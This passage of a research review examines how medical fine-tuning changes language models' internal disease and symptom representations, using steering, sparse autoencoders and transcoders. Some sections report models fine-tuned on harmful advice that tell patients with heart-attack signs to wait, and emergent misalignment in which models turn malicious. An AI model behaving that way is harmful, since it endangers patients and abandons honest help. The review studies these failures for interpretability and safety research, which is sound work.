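To test whether the models use these categories, the researchers asked each model to choose a note's chapter from 17 lettered options. They then changed the hidden state at the last token of the prompt using the correct chapter's direction and measured the change in the probability of the correct letter. They tried both adding and subtracting the direction, at strengths from 1 to 100 and at every layer. They chose the best combination on half of the notes and tested it on the other half.

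Almost any procedure with so many settings can find something that raises a score, so the study needed several controls. The researchers designed four:

- They shuffled the chapter labels and rebuilt the directions, to check that the procedure doesn't find useful directions without real categories.
- They added the direction of a wrong chapter, to check that any push towards medical content isn't enough.
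- They added random directions of the same size.
- They added the direction that most directly makes the model produce the correct letter, to check that the chapter direction isn't just a hidden form of it.

Random directions usually had much smaller effects, and on some models they did harm. The direction for the answer letter did not reproduce the effect either. In Qwen3-8B-Base, its cosine with the chapter directions was only 0.003. These are the results for the medical models and their general relatives:

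| Model | Probability of the correct letter | Change from steering | Change beyond random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 0.376 | +0.069 | +0.044 |
| II-Medical-8B | 0.111 | +0.078 | +0.064 |
| Gemma 3 4B, instruction-tuned | 0.443 | +0.015 | +0.011 |
| MedGemma 4B | 0.483 | +0.006 | −0.003 |
| Gemma 3 27B, instruction-tuned | 0.553 | +0.001 | 0.000 |
| MedGemma 27B (text-only) | 0.496 | +0.019 | +0.025 |

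Steering had a positive effect on all eleven models, although the confidence intervals for the two general Gemma 27B models included zero. The evidence that models use the chapters is therefore strong for Qwen and weaker for Gemma.

In the Qwen family, steering worked best at layers about 60% to 85% of the way through the model, although the chapters could be decoded at almost every layer. At the effective layers of Qwen3-8B-Base, changing the steering strength moved the probability of the correct letter by up to 0.283, compared with 0.022 at other layers where the chapters were just as decodable. A study that measured only decodability could therefore miss a large change in how much a category affects the answer.

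The prompt also paired each chapter's name with the wrong range of codes from the seventh option onwards. For example, it gave circulatory disease the codes 460 to 519, which belong to respiratory disease. These errors might interfere more with a medical model that has learned the codes well than with a general model, so differences in the starting probabilities are hard to interpret.

The same wrong ranges appear in the study's table of notes per chapter, whose counts add up to 9,217 instead of 8,617. The researchers probably sorted the notes correctly, because the table has only 89 notes under "sense organs", where it gives the range for circulatory disease, and a hospital would have far more circulatory patients than that. But the last chapter, "symptoms, signs and ill-defined conditions", has the range for injuries and poisoning, and the table has no separate injury chapter, so it is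 unclear whether even the one chapter devoted to symptoms consists mainly of them.

### Intact categories behind a fixed answer

II-Medical-8B gave the same letter for about 98% of the notes. Its accuracy was 6.2%, barely above the 5.9% expected from guessing among 17 options. Judged by its answers alone, the model seems no longer able to recognise broad categories.

Its hidden states suggest otherwise. Just before the answer, their average projection was +74 on the direction of the correct chapter and −4.9 on those of the wrong chapters. By the study's statistical measure, this was the clearest separation in any of the eleven models. Adding the correct chapter's direction raised the probability of the correct letter from 0.062 to 0.135, an increase of 0.073. Random directions raised it by only 0.016. (The paper describes the effect as roughly 35 times the random one, but these figures give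 a ratio of about 4.6. Its main results also list the starting probability as 0.111.)

The likely cause is the format of the test. Intelligent Internet trained the model on long worked solutions and recommends asking it to reason step by step before answering. In this test, the model had to answer immediately with a letter, using at most ten tokens. With more room to reason, the same model averaged 70.5% on ten medical question sets in its developer's own tests. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compare this to another 2026 study, which attributed apparent triage failures to the answer format.

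The result is a warning for anyone who tests the hypothesis through a model's answers, because a medical model can fail to name a category for reasons unrelated to how it represents that category. However, the projection of +74 doesn't show that medical training strengthened the model's representation of the chapters, because the paper gives no matching figure for Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-8B-Base.

The category may also be active at different times in the medical model. As each model wrote up to 2,000 tokens about a note, the researchers measured the correct chapter's projection minus the average over all chapters. In II-Medical-8B, this difference was close to zero at the start and rose later, with peaks on words related to the diagnosis. In Qwen3.5-27B, a general model, it stayed high from about the 100th token. A category that appears mainly alongside specific diagnostic words would be a variant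 of the proposed pattern. But II-Medical-8B and Qwen3-8B-Base had different tasks, because the chat models wrote an assessment of the patient and the base models continued the note.

### How much the categories matter in free text

Chapter directions have a modest effect when a model writes its own diagnosis. The researchers steered three general models at every token while each wrote diagnoses for 1,624 notes. Steering towards the correct chapter added 1.1 to 2.3 correct diagnoses per 100 notes. Steering in random directions did not help, and steering towards wrong chapters made the results worse. The gain in one of the three models was not statistically significant on its own, but the combined evidence was strong (p = 0.0005).

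To test whether stronger activity along a chapter direction goes with better answers, a senior orthopaedic resident and a medical student compared answers from Qwen3.5-27B to 38 questions about bones, joints and muscles. Overall, they preferred the answer with more activity along the musculoskeletal direction 56% of the time, which could be due to chance. In the quarter of comparisons where the activity differed most, they preferred it 76% of the time.

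These results suggest that weakening a category through medical fine-tuning might do little damage to ordinary answers. However, neither test used a medical model, and discharge summaries contain so much other information that a separate push towards the right organ system adds little. Weakening a category could do more damage when the input is a short message with few clues.

### Gemma and MedGemma

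Comparing the 27-billion-parameter Gemma models comes closest to isolating the effect of medical text. According to the *MedGemma Technical Report*, the text-only MedGemma 27B differs from Gemma 3 only in its post-training, which followed the Gemma 3 recipe with medical material added. The instruction-tuned Gemma 3 27B had much the same training without that material, so it is close to a control.

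The effect of medical text is harder to isolate in the 4-billion-parameter pair. Before the continued pretraining of MedGemma 4B, Google retrained its image encoder on more than 33 million medical images with text. Changes in the model's hidden states could come from the encoder retraining or the continued pretraining, as well as from medical text.

Steering with the chapter directions affected the medical model more than its counterpart at 27B but less at 4B, where random directions did slightly better in the medical model than the correct chapter's direction. Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute the 4B result to the dictionary, which they borrowed from the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 4B. That may be right, but they also borrowed a dictionary for MedGemma 27B, from the pretrained Gemma 3 27B, and steering worked there. Training a new dictionary on MedGemma 4B, as they did for II-Medical-8B,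 would test the explanation.

The strength of the push is another problem. In a separate calibration, the typical distance between chapters was 667 units in the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 4B and 18 units in Qwen3-8B-Base. A push of 100 units is therefore about 15% of that distance in the first model and more than five times the distance in the second. The push worked best at 100 units in all six Gemma models, but that was the largest strength tested, so a larger one might have worked better. If medical training changed the scale of MedGemma's hidden states, the same push would have a different effect even if the model relied on the chapters just as much.

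Role prompts provide a comparison that doesn't depend on the size of a push. The researchers told each model that it was a specialist in the field of the note's chapter, or in a different field. In all ten models with reported results, the matching role moved the hidden states further towards the correct chapter than the mismatched role did. The matching role also raised accuracy compared with giving no role:

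| Gain in accuracy from a matching role (percentage points) | Gemma 3, instruction-tuned | MedGemma |
|---|---|---|
| 4B | 8.2 | 7.4 |
| 27B | 4.7 | 5.9 |

Naming a specialty helped MedGemma about as much as it helped Gemma. If medical training had badly weakened the broad categories, naming one should have helped MedGemma less at both model sizes.

Marinescu, Gruber and Fajardo (2025), in *Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models*, also compared Gemma 3 27B with MedGemma 27B, without using a feature dictionary. They gave the models short sentences such as "A patient has headache" and "A patient was diagnosed with COPD". They then tested whether the hidden states formed clusters, with symptoms sorted into groups and diseases sorted by medical specialty. For each sentence, they calculated a silhouette score,

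*s* = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*),

where *a* is the average distance to other sentences in the same group and *b* is the average distance to those in the nearest other group. A score near 1 means that the groups are well separated, and a negative score means that the sentence is closer to another group than to its own.

| Average silhouette score | Gemma 3 27B | MedGemma 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Diseases, best layer | −0.01 ± 0.04 | −0.03 ± 0.04 |
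| Symptoms, best layer | −0.10 ± 0.06 | −0.08 ± 0.05 |
| Diseases, average over layers | −0.21 | −0.22 |
| Symptoms, average over layers | −0.28 | −0.30 |
| Diseases, last layer | −0.01 ± 0.04 | −0.03 ± 0.04 |
| Symptoms, last layer | −0.13 ± 0.07 | −0.16 ± 0.07 |

At the best layer, diseases score slightly lower in MedGemma and symptoms slightly higher, as the hypothesis predicts, but both differences are well within the margin of error. By the other two measures, symptoms instead score lower in MedGemma.

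Both rows at each layer test categories. The symptom score measures how well symptoms form broader groups, not the strength of specific symptoms, so a model that distinguished headache from dizziness more sharply could get a lower score.

All the scores are negative, so neither model had clear clusters for medical training to weaken. The method can find clusters in other models, such as Qwen 32B, where the best scores were 0.21 for diseases and 0.24 for symptoms. The Gemma scores may be low partly because the points collapsed in the middle layers before separating again later. This happened in both Gemma and MedGemma, so medical training probably did not cause it.

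Before calculating the scores, Marinescu and colleagues compressed the hidden states to 30 dimensions with UMAP, a method that preserves which points are neighbours better than it preserves distances. The original hidden states could contain a category direction that doesn't produce a cluster after this step. That would explain how one study could read disease chapters from Gemma models while the other found almost no grouping by specialty.

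One difference between Gemma and MedGemma did exceed the margin of error, in predicting patients' ages rather than diseases or symptoms. In the last layer, a linear regression on the compressed hidden states explained 63% of the variation in age for Gemma and 90% for MedGemma. Averaged over all layers, it explained 78% for both, so a difference at a single layer can be misleading.

The knowledge maps also suggest that researchers should choose the layer separately for each model. The maps combine the clustering results with three other methods: activation patching, removing layers, and measuring how sensitive answers are to each layer's weights. Most of the evidence of medical knowledge came from the first half of the layers in Llama 3.3 70B, but from the second half in Qwen 32B and GPT-OSS 120B.

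### Models tuned for a single diagnosis

Older research on smaller models shows that narrow fine-tuning can make the trained categories dominate a model's hidden states. In *Diagnosing Transformers*, Hsu, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned BERT and four similar models on 2,907 pathology reports from prostate cancer patients. Each model has 110 million parameters and classifies text but doesn't write answers. In each task, the model chose between two or three labels, for example to indicate whether the cancer had spread to the seminal vesicles.

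To see where the models changed, the researchers measured the distances between the hidden states of 1,000 reports at each layer, then correlated the distances before and after fine-tuning. The early layers changed little. Changes usually began in the middle layers and grew towards the output. In the final layer of the fine-tuned models, two directions accounted for 95% of the variance on average, and most reports clustered by label.

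The trained labels became more prominent rather than fading, and everything else became small by comparison. A probe might still read other information from the remaining 5% of the variance. General medical models learn from questions about thousands of conditions, so their hidden states probably don't become this concentrated.

Rare categories may be an exception. One task was to identify the main Gleason grade, which measures how aggressive a tumour looks. Only 3% of reports had grade 5. After fine-tuning, PubMedBERT, which was pretrained only on biomedical abstracts, recognised 67% of the grade 5 tumours, while the other four models recognised 94% to 100%. Hsu and colleagues concluded that PubMedBERT had overfitted to the few examples. The test set contained only about ten grade 5 reports, so a few reports could change the result.

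Jiang, Zhou and Parde (2026), in *What Do LLMs Know About Alzheimer's Disease?*, came closer to comparing a diagnosis with its signs. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B to detect Alzheimer's disease in transcripts of speech from two collections, Pitt, in which people describe a picture of a kitchen with an overflowing sink, and CCC, in which they have ordinary conversations. Fine-tuning raised the F1 score, averaged over the two labels, from 0.44 to 0.83 on Pitt and from 0.50 to 0.82 on CCC.

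The researchers then trained a probe to predict the diagnosis from the hidden state at the end of each transcript. They scored every token in two example transcripts using the layer 15 probe directions from the base and fine-tuned models. In the picture description, the scores changed on marks for hesitations and corrections, but also on words such as "lady", "sink" and "overflowing". In the conversation, the largest changes were on fillers such as "oh" and "yeah", repeated phrases and common pronouns.

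Hesitation and repetition can be signs of Alzheimer's disease, so these changes somewhat resemble the stronger symptom features that the hypothesis predicts. But the broad category did not weaken, because the model became much better at distinguishing people with the disease from people without it. This improvement is expected, since training rewarded that distinction. The prompt for the Pitt transcripts also explained the hesitation marks and how to use them in a diagnosis, so the model did not have to learn their importance during training.

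Two transcripts are too few to establish a general pattern, and Jiang and colleagues give no average changes for different types of words. A token's score could also change because the two probe directions differ, even if its hidden state stayed the same.

Another problem is that anyone who describes the picture is likely to mention "sink" and "lady", whether or not they have Alzheimer's disease. People with the disease produced 81% of the Pitt transcripts, compared with 54% of the CCC transcripts. If the probe was trained on both collections together, it could have associated any word typical of the picture with Alzheimer's disease. Training a separate probe on each collection would show how much of the change was related to the disease.

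## A controlled experiment with correct and harmful medical advice

The closest before-and-after test of named medical features comes from *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (Ciaperoni, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2026). The researchers fine-tuned a small Qwen model on harmful answers to medical questions and trained a second copy on correct answers as a control. In the model trained on harmful answers, a feature for chest pain on exertion weakened, although under the hypothesis, a feature for such a specific symptom should strengthen. A feature for the much broader group of poisoning and trauma emergencies strengthened.

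An earlier version of the paper listed different features, which fit the hypothesis much better. Both versions used the same method at the same layer, so the disagreement is a reason to doubt both lists.

### Why compare two models

Ciaperoni and colleagues ran the experiment to illustrate an argument about updates to AI models. Most interpretability methods examine one model at a time. If a medical chatbot stops telling people with chest pain to go to hospital after further training, these methods can show what the new version relies on, but not whether the old version relied on it too.

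Running the same analysis on both chatbots solves that problem but leaves another. Fine-tuning changes many things inside a model, and most of them may have nothing to do with the advice about chest pain. The authors therefore want researchers to explain the change in behaviour itself. If *B*(*M*) is a model's score for some behaviour, the thing to explain is

Δ*B* = *B*(*M*_after) − *B*(*M*_before).

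They list ten requirements for a good explanation. For example, researchers should measure both models in the same way, repeat the result with reworded prompts and new training runs, and show that intervening on the proposed cause changes the behaviour. They should also train a placebo model, using the same fine-tuning process on data without the harmful content, and check that the explanation doesn't apply to it.

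The paper argues that developers need to do more than test how a model behaves. A test can reveal that a model recommends urgent care less often but not why, so developers can't predict whether the problem will return after the next update. The paper also argues that each existing method for comparing models is not enough on its own. CKA shows where two models differ but not whether the difference matters. A feature dictionary names the difference but doesn't tie it to the training data. Activation patching shows that the difference has a causal role but doesn't describe it in terms an auditor would understand.

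This is a fair description of the existing methods. But the paper offers a checklist, not a new method, and its own feature analysis doesn't meet the placebo requirement.

### Urgent-care advice

Ciaperoni and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which has half a billion parameters and 24 layers, in a setting that *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner et al., 2025) introduced. The harmful training answers play down symptoms and discourage people from seeking timely care. Ciaperoni and colleagues also trained a placebo model from the same base model with the same LoRA configuration, but on correct answers.

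The researchers then gave each model 150 requests for medical advice, of which 93 described urgent situations. They measured how often the model recommended immediate medical help in those 93 cases:

| Model | Recommended urgent care | Prompts out of 93 | Change from the base model (confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 29.0% | 27 | |
| Harmful advice | 10.8% | 10 | −18.3 points (−29.0 to −8.6) |
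| Placebo, correct advice | 36.6% | 34 | +7.5 points (−4.3 to 18.3) |

The harmful model scored 25.8 points below the placebo, with an interval of 14.0 to 37.6 points. Further training on medical text therefore can't explain the drop by itself, and the harmful content must have contributed. Two more training runs with different random seeds gave similar results, and the three runs scored between 8.6% and 10.8%.

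The placebo result is less certain. Fine-tuning on correct advice may have made the model better at recognising emergencies, but the interval also includes a small decline.

One limitation is that the base model recommended urgent care in fewer than a third of the urgent cases. A model this small may represent medical emergencies only weakly even before fine-tuning, so the results may not apply to models that doctors or patients would use.

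The earlier version of the paper reported a much larger fall, from 90% to 20% on 15 prompts. But a score of 90% would require 13.5 correct answers, and both percentages also appear in a hypothetical example elsewhere in the paper, so the revised figures are the ones to use.

### The word "mild" and the training examples

To find out which words in a prompt influenced the answers, the researchers used integrated gradients. This method scales the vectors for the prompt's tokens from zero up to their full values and adds up each token's influence along the way. If **x**ᵢ is the vector for token *i* and *F* is the model's score for a word in the answer, the token's attribution is

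**x**ᵢ · ∫₀¹ ∇ᵢ*F*(*a***x**) d*a*.

They combined these scores over all the words in the answer, and subtracted the base model's result from the harmful model's.

In an example prompt containing the words "mild" and "headache", the harmful model gave the most weight to "headache". But compared with the base model, the weight of "mild" had increased more. This was true in all three training runs. An analysis of the harmful model alone would not have shown this increase.

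"Mild" describes severity and is neither a disease category nor a symptom, so the finding supports neither half of the hypothesis. It suggests that the model had learned to give more weight to reasons not to worry. However, the evidence comes from one example prompt, and attribution scores don't show how the model processes a word internally.

The training examples are consistent with this result. The harmful model answered one prompt with advice to relax and wait, so Ciaperoni and colleagues searched the training data for the most similar question and answer. The question described a patient with chest pressure spreading to the jaw, lightheadedness and shortness of breath. The answer recommended relaxing, waiting a few more days and contacting a professional only if the symptoms persisted.

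Similar wording doesn't prove that an example influenced the model, so the researchers also compared gradients:

influence score = cos(∇*L*(observed answer), ∇*L*(training example)),

where *L* is the prediction loss and the gradients cover only the LoRA parameters. A high score means that training on the example pushes the weights in a direction that makes the observed answer more likely. The highest-scoring example described shortness of breath and jaw discomfort as possible signs of a heart attack, then blamed them on anxiety or muscle strain. The rest of the top ten also delayed care, in a range of different emergencies.

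A model could learn from such examples without losing its category for heart disease or its feature for chest pain. The first part of the top example explicitly links chest pain to a heart attack. The examples all teach the model to recommend waiting, whatever the emergency.

### The last three layers

Ciaperoni and colleagues used linear CKA to find where the harmful model differed most from the base model. The early layers remained similar, and the models diverged in the last three, most at layer 22. When the researchers reworded the prompts or repeated the fine-tuning with another seed, the new layer-by-layer profile had a correlation of 0.99 with the original.

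They then tested layer 22 with activation patching, using another model's hidden states at each step of the answer:

| Model writing the answer | Its normal urgent-care rate | Source of the layer 22 states | Source's normal rate | Rate after patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 10.8% | Base | 29.0% | 22.6% |
| Base | 29.0% | Harmful | 10.8% | 10.8% |
| Placebo | 36.6% | Base | 29.0% | 28.0% |

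Patching hidden states from the base model into the harmful model at layer 22 raised the harmful model's rate by 11.8 points (interval 2.2 to 20.4). Patching in the opposite direction lowered the base model's rate to exactly that of the harmful model. The hidden states at layer 22 therefore contain much of what makes the two models behave differently.

The authors also conclude that the effect is specific to the harmful training, because patching did not raise the placebo's rate. The table suggests a simpler explanation. In all three cases, the patched model's rate moved towards that of the model that supplied the hidden states. The placebo's rate started above the base model's, so it fell, although the interval for that change (−20.4 to 2.2 points) includes zero. Only two layers come after layer 22, so a patch there carries over nearly everything the source model has computed about the next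 word.

The experiment therefore shows that the change is present by layer 22, but it could have started much earlier. As a control, the researchers patched layer 3, after which the harmful model's rate was 7.5%, 15.1 points lower than after patching layer 22. But the two models are still very similar at layer 3, so the patch had little to transfer. Patching layer 12 or 18 would have been more informative.

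A language model also rated the safety of the answers from 1 to 5. The average was 3.57 for the base model and 1.97 for the harmful model, and patching raised the harmful model's average to 3.73. Patching therefore fully restored the safety rating, but it restored only 11 of the 17 urgent-care recommendations the harmful model had lost. Advice can evidently become safer overall without telling the patient to seek urgent care.

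Finally, the researchers trained a linear probe on hidden states at layer 22 to tell the two models' answers apart. It was more than 90% accurate. Subtracting the probe's direction from the harmful model's hidden states moved an example answer towards safer advice. But such a probe can use any difference between the models' answers, including tone, so its success doesn't show that it found a medical concept.

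### Which medical features changed

For the feature analysis, Ciaperoni and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on hidden states at layer 22, pooled from the base and harmful models as they processed 400 medical prompts. They ranked the features by their average change in activation and named the most changed ones by hand, after reading the ten prompts that activated each feature most strongly. The two versions of the paper give these results:

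| | Earlier version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Share of features active at once | 3.1% | 1.6% |
| Features that weakened | Medical emergency; severe multi-system emergency symptoms | Cognitive, mood and confusion symptoms; acute injuries, burns and toxic exposures; exertional and positional chest pain |
| Features that strengthened | Pain with swelling and stiffness; bites and foreign object swallowing | Diet and long-term risk reduction; poisoning, overdose and traumatic injury emergencies |
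| Authors' interpretation | A shift from emergencies to symptoms | A shift from acute symptoms to long-term risk reduction |

The earlier list roughly fits the hypothesis, since two broad emergency features weakened while a fairly specific kind of pain strengthened. The fit is imperfect because "medical emergency" describes a problem's urgency, not the organ or class of disease involved, and a bite is an event rather than a symptom.

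The revised list doesn't show the same pattern. Chest pain on exertion is a standard example of a specific symptom, but its feature weakened. The feature for cognitive and mood symptoms also weakened, though it covers a group of complaints and could count as either broad or specific. The feature for acute injuries, burns and toxic exposures weakened too, which fits the hypothesis because this group is broad. But both features that strengthened are also broad.

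Two features in the revised list are hard to tell apart. "Acute injuries, burns and toxic exposures" weakened, while "poisoning, overdose and traumatic injury emergencies" strengthened. The authors' summary includes the loss of acute symptoms but omits this gain.

The labels may be too vague to capture a real difference between the two features. Or fine-tuning may have rotated a single concept, and the pooled dictionary may have learned a separate entry for each model. Adding up the two features' contributions along a common injury direction would test the second explanation.

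### Why the two lists might differ

The dictionary's training data may be part of the problem. The researchers used GPT-5.2 to expand their initial prompts into the set of 400, so many may be variations on the same themes. The set is also far smaller than the one O'Neill and colleagues used for their medical dictionaries. With so few prompts, the features may reflect which topics happened to be in the set, and a new training run could easily group those topics differently.

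The revised dictionary was also sparser, with about half the earlier one's share of features active at once. Sparsity alone can affect how a dictionary separates broad concepts from specific ones. The revised dictionary had a slightly lower reconstruction error (0.0051, compared with 0.0055), but without the variance of the hidden states, these figures don't show how much information either dictionary missed.

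Ten prompts provide little evidence for naming a feature. If eight of them concern chest pain and all ten are about whether to go to hospital, the feature might represent chest pain or the decision to seek care. The researchers could have distinguished between these by testing each feature on new prompts, such as ones about chest pain after an obvious muscle strain or an urgent problem without pain.

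The choice of layer makes this more likely to matter because hidden states near the end of a model often reflect what it is about to write. A harmful model about to recommend a better diet might activate a feature for long-term risk even if it detects the emergency as well as before.

The most important gap is that the placebo model did not go through the feature analysis. The change from the base model to the harmful model combines two effects:

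harmful − base = (harmful − placebo) + (placebo − base).

For the urgent-care rates, this gives −18.3 = −25.8 + 7.5. The first term on the right is the effect of making the advice harmful, and the second, which the hypothesis is about, is the effect of ordinary medical fine-tuning.

For the features, only the combined effect of medical training and harmful content is known. If the activation of the chest-pain feature fell by 0.3, for example, correct medical training might have raised it by 0.2 while the harmful content lowered it by 0.5. The hypothesis would then be right about ordinary medical fine-tuning, although the published result seems to contradict it. Likewise, the earlier version's apparent support for the hypothesis could have come entirely from the harmful content.

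Running the existing autoencoder on the placebo model would be an easy first check, but its dictionary might fit that model less well because the training data came from the other two. It would be better to train a new dictionary on all three models and repeat the analysis with several seeds.

Ciaperoni and colleagues also tested larger Qwen models, including one with 4 billion parameters, but they don't name the features that changed in those models. They also tested Steerling 8B, a model designed to have interpretable internal concepts. In that experiment, they put examples in the prompt and left the weights unchanged, so the results don't show the effects of fine-tuning.

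### A change of persona

Training on harmful medical advice might change a model's general character and leave its medical concepts largely intact. This explanation comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow way makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. Betley and colleagues first described the effect in 2025, after a model they had trained to write insecure code began giving malicious answers to ordinary questions.

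*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* proposes that a model learns to imitate many kinds of characters during its original training, including cruel and dishonest ones. Fine-tuning on harmful advice can then strengthen a character of this kind, because imitating someone who gives bad advice makes the training answers more probable. In this explanation, the model's behaviour changes well beyond medicine because the character also has other habits.

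OpenAI researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 health questions with correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong answers, and did the same in several other fields. From a dictionary of 2.1 million features, they identified ten that most strongly controlled misaligned behaviour. One of these, the "toxic persona" feature, responds to the speech of morally questionable characters. The change in its activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o made it give malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models reduced such answers.

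The toxic persona feature was also an early sign of misalignment. It became noticeably more active when only 5% of the health answers were subtly wrong, while the misalignment score was still zero. The score rose above zero when 25% of the answers were wrong.

An "understatement" feature may be more relevant to the urgent-care result. It responds to stories that play down the importance of events, and subtly wrong advice tended to activate it. The words most closely associated with it include "harmless", "casually" and "ordinary". A similar feature in the small Qwen model could explain why "mild" gained influence and why the model told people with serious symptoms to wait. Ciaperoni and colleagues did not test for one, so this is a guess.

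*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* includes the control that the Qwen feature analysis lacks. The paper fine-tunes four models with 7 to 27 billion parameters on either harmful or correct medical advice, then subtracts the feature activations of the correct-advice model from those of the harmful-advice model. This should cancel out changes that come from medical training in general.

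In the harmful models, features for sarcasm, manipulation, role-play and attempts to bypass a model's restrictions were stronger, while features for refusal, empathetic language, crisis response and the model's identity as an assistant were weaker. These were the groups that changed consistently across the models, but most of the 200 features with the largest shifts in each direction had no clear connection to alignment.

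The researchers also tried to reverse the effects of the harmful medical training by strengthening individual features that it had weakened:

| Model | Feature strengthened | Misaligned answers before | Misaligned answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Claims about being an assistant | 22.9% | 1.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Warnings about safety and consent | 20.7% | 2.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Polite expressions of uncertainty | 27.5% | 1.3% |

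None of these features represents a disease or a symptom, yet each removed most of the misaligned behaviour. For comparison, the models trained on correct medical advice gave misaligned answers at most 0.4% of the time.

The same study found that the size of a feature's change did not predict how strongly it affected behaviour. The most changed features in the small Qwen model therefore may not have caused the fall in urgent-care advice. Ciaperoni and colleagues acknowledge this in their revised version, where they describe the link between the features and the advice as a correlation. They patched entire hidden states and did not test the chest-pain feature on its own.

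Evidence also suggests that the relevant persona directions exist before harmful training begins. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified a small set of directions shared across unrelated subjects. Removing them from the hidden states during fine-tuning prevented broad misalignment. Adding them to the original model produced it, and larger additions had stronger effects. This result comes from a single model, but Soligo and colleagues' *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025) also found that training in different subjects leads to similar directions.

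Recovery can generalize as broadly as misalignment does. In the OpenAI experiments, 35 training steps on correct health advice almost eliminated the misalignment caused by training on insecure code, reducing the misalignment score to 0.5%. The health advice plausibly restored a general tendency to be helpful, since it seems unlikely to have repaired the model's knowledge of programming.

The persona explanation is therefore well supported for broad misalignment but less certain for the urgent-care result, because the two kinds of experiment measured different things. The study of four models scored behaviour with eight open-ended questions, such as what a model would do with unlimited power, and none described a medical emergency. It measured features with 44 prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. In the OpenAI version of that set, ten prompts concerned health. Most medical features would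 have been inactive on the other 34, so a change in the representation of chest pain could have gone unnoticed.

A model could also learn to play down emergencies without becoming malicious in general. Removing the persona directions during training prevented harmful behaviour from spreading, but a model trained that way might still have learned to give the bad medical advice in its training data.

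The two explanations could describe the same feature. After reading ten messages about severe chest pain that activate a feature, a researcher could reasonably name it "crisis response" or "medical emergency". If the feature weakened, the model might have become worse at recognising emergencies, or it might still recognise them but no longer respond appropriately.

Testing the features separately in the harmful model would help distinguish these possibilities. Researchers could restore only the chest-pain feature to its original strength and measure how often the model recommends urgent care for chest pain, then do the same with a persona or understatement feature. They could also ask the model which organ is probably affected, without asking for advice. If it still answered "the heart" but told the patient to wait when asked for advice, the harmful training would have changed its response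 to a heart problem more than its ability to recognise one.

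## Diagnostic pathways before and after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning could leave a model's medical features as strong as before and still change its diagnoses by altering how the features influence one another. In *Efficient Transcoder Adaptation for Fine-Tuned Models*, Tan, Xue and colleagues (2026) traced these influences in Gemma 2 2B before and after medical fine-tuning. In their main example, the fine-tuned model reached a diagnosis of HIV through broad categories such as immune deficiency, which the original model had not used. This contradicts half of the hypothesis, that categories weaken. The other half fits the results better, because features tied to the words of the prompt, including its symptoms, also became more common.

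### Transcoders

A sparse autoencoder describes what a hidden state contains, but not how the model computed it. Much of that computation happens in the MLP layers, where a single concept can involve thousands of neurons. A transcoder is a wider, sparser network that imitates an MLP layer, so that researchers can follow a few features instead. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, gave it the same encoder, decoder and sparsity penalty as a standard sparse autoencoder, but trained it to predict the MLP's output instead of rebuilding its own input. If **x** is the input to the MLP, TC(**x**) the transcoder's output and *z*ᵢ the activation of feature *i*, training minimises

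L = ‖MLP(**x**) − TC(**x**)‖² + λ Σᵢ *z*ᵢ.

A transcoder's features seem about as easy to interpret as an autoencoder's. Dunefsky and colleagues examined 50 random features from each without knowing which was which, and found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder's and 38 of the autoencoder's.

Transcoders make it simple to calculate how much one feature contributes to another in a later layer. For features *i* and *j* at the same token, the direct contribution is

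*z*ᵢ (**d**ᵢ · **e**ⱼ),

where **d**ᵢ is the direction that feature *i* writes and **e**ⱼ is the direction that feature *j* reads. Suppose a thrush feature has an activation of 3, and its dot product with an immune-deficiency feature is 0.4. It then adds 1.2 to that feature's input. The dot product is the same for every prompt, so fine-tuning can change the contribution either by changing how strongly the thrush feature fires or by changing the connection.

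### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph maps these contributions for one prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features and the possible next tokens, and its edges are the contributions between them. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) also include error nodes for what the transcoders fail to reproduce. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so they keep only the nodes and edges with the most influence on the answer. Their default settings remove about 90% of the nodes and lose about 20% of the explained behaviour.

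The remaining graph is still hard to read, so researchers combine similar features into groups called supernodes. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate this but found no automatic method that produced all the groupings they needed. Grouping can change which concepts seem important. For example, ten features for different viruses and bacteria might each contribute a negligible-looking 0.1 to a later feature, but grouped into a "pathogens" supernode they would contribute 1.0.

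The graphs also take the model's attention as given, so they show what information attention moved from one word to another, but not why. Ameisen and colleagues describe a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph showed that the model answered "B" because of a feature on the text of option B, but not how it identified that option as correct. Many medical exam questions are also multiple-choice.

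### Fine-tuning with frozen attention

Transcoders approximate only MLP layers, so they would not capture any changes that fine-tuning made to the attention weights. Tan and colleagues therefore froze the attention weights and trained only the MLPs, using 10,178 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, 853 examples from Symptom2Disease and 13,310 from DDXPlus.

Attention can change even when its weights are frozen during fine-tuning. Attention in layer 10, for example, receives hidden states altered by the retrained MLPs in earlier layers, so it may attend to different words than before. An attribution graph would include the result of that change but not explain why it happened.

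The design also limits which medical models the results apply to, since most developers don't freeze attention. In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) compared a mathematics model with a version trained on worked reasoning to measure how much can change outside the MLPs. The two models disagreed on the most likely next token 39.2% of the time. Giving the original model all of the reasoning model's weights except those in the MLPs reduced this to 28.5%, removing about a quarter of the disagreement without changing the MLPs.

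Tan and colleagues tested their model on CUPCase, a collection of uncommon patient cases. BERTScore measures how closely a written answer resembles the reference answer:

| Model | Accuracy (%) | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 50.79 | 51.21 |
| Fine-tuned with frozen attention | 52.27 | 56.36 |
| Fine-tuned with all weights trainable | 50.06 | 54.18 |
| II-Medical-8B | 66.45 | 60.26 |

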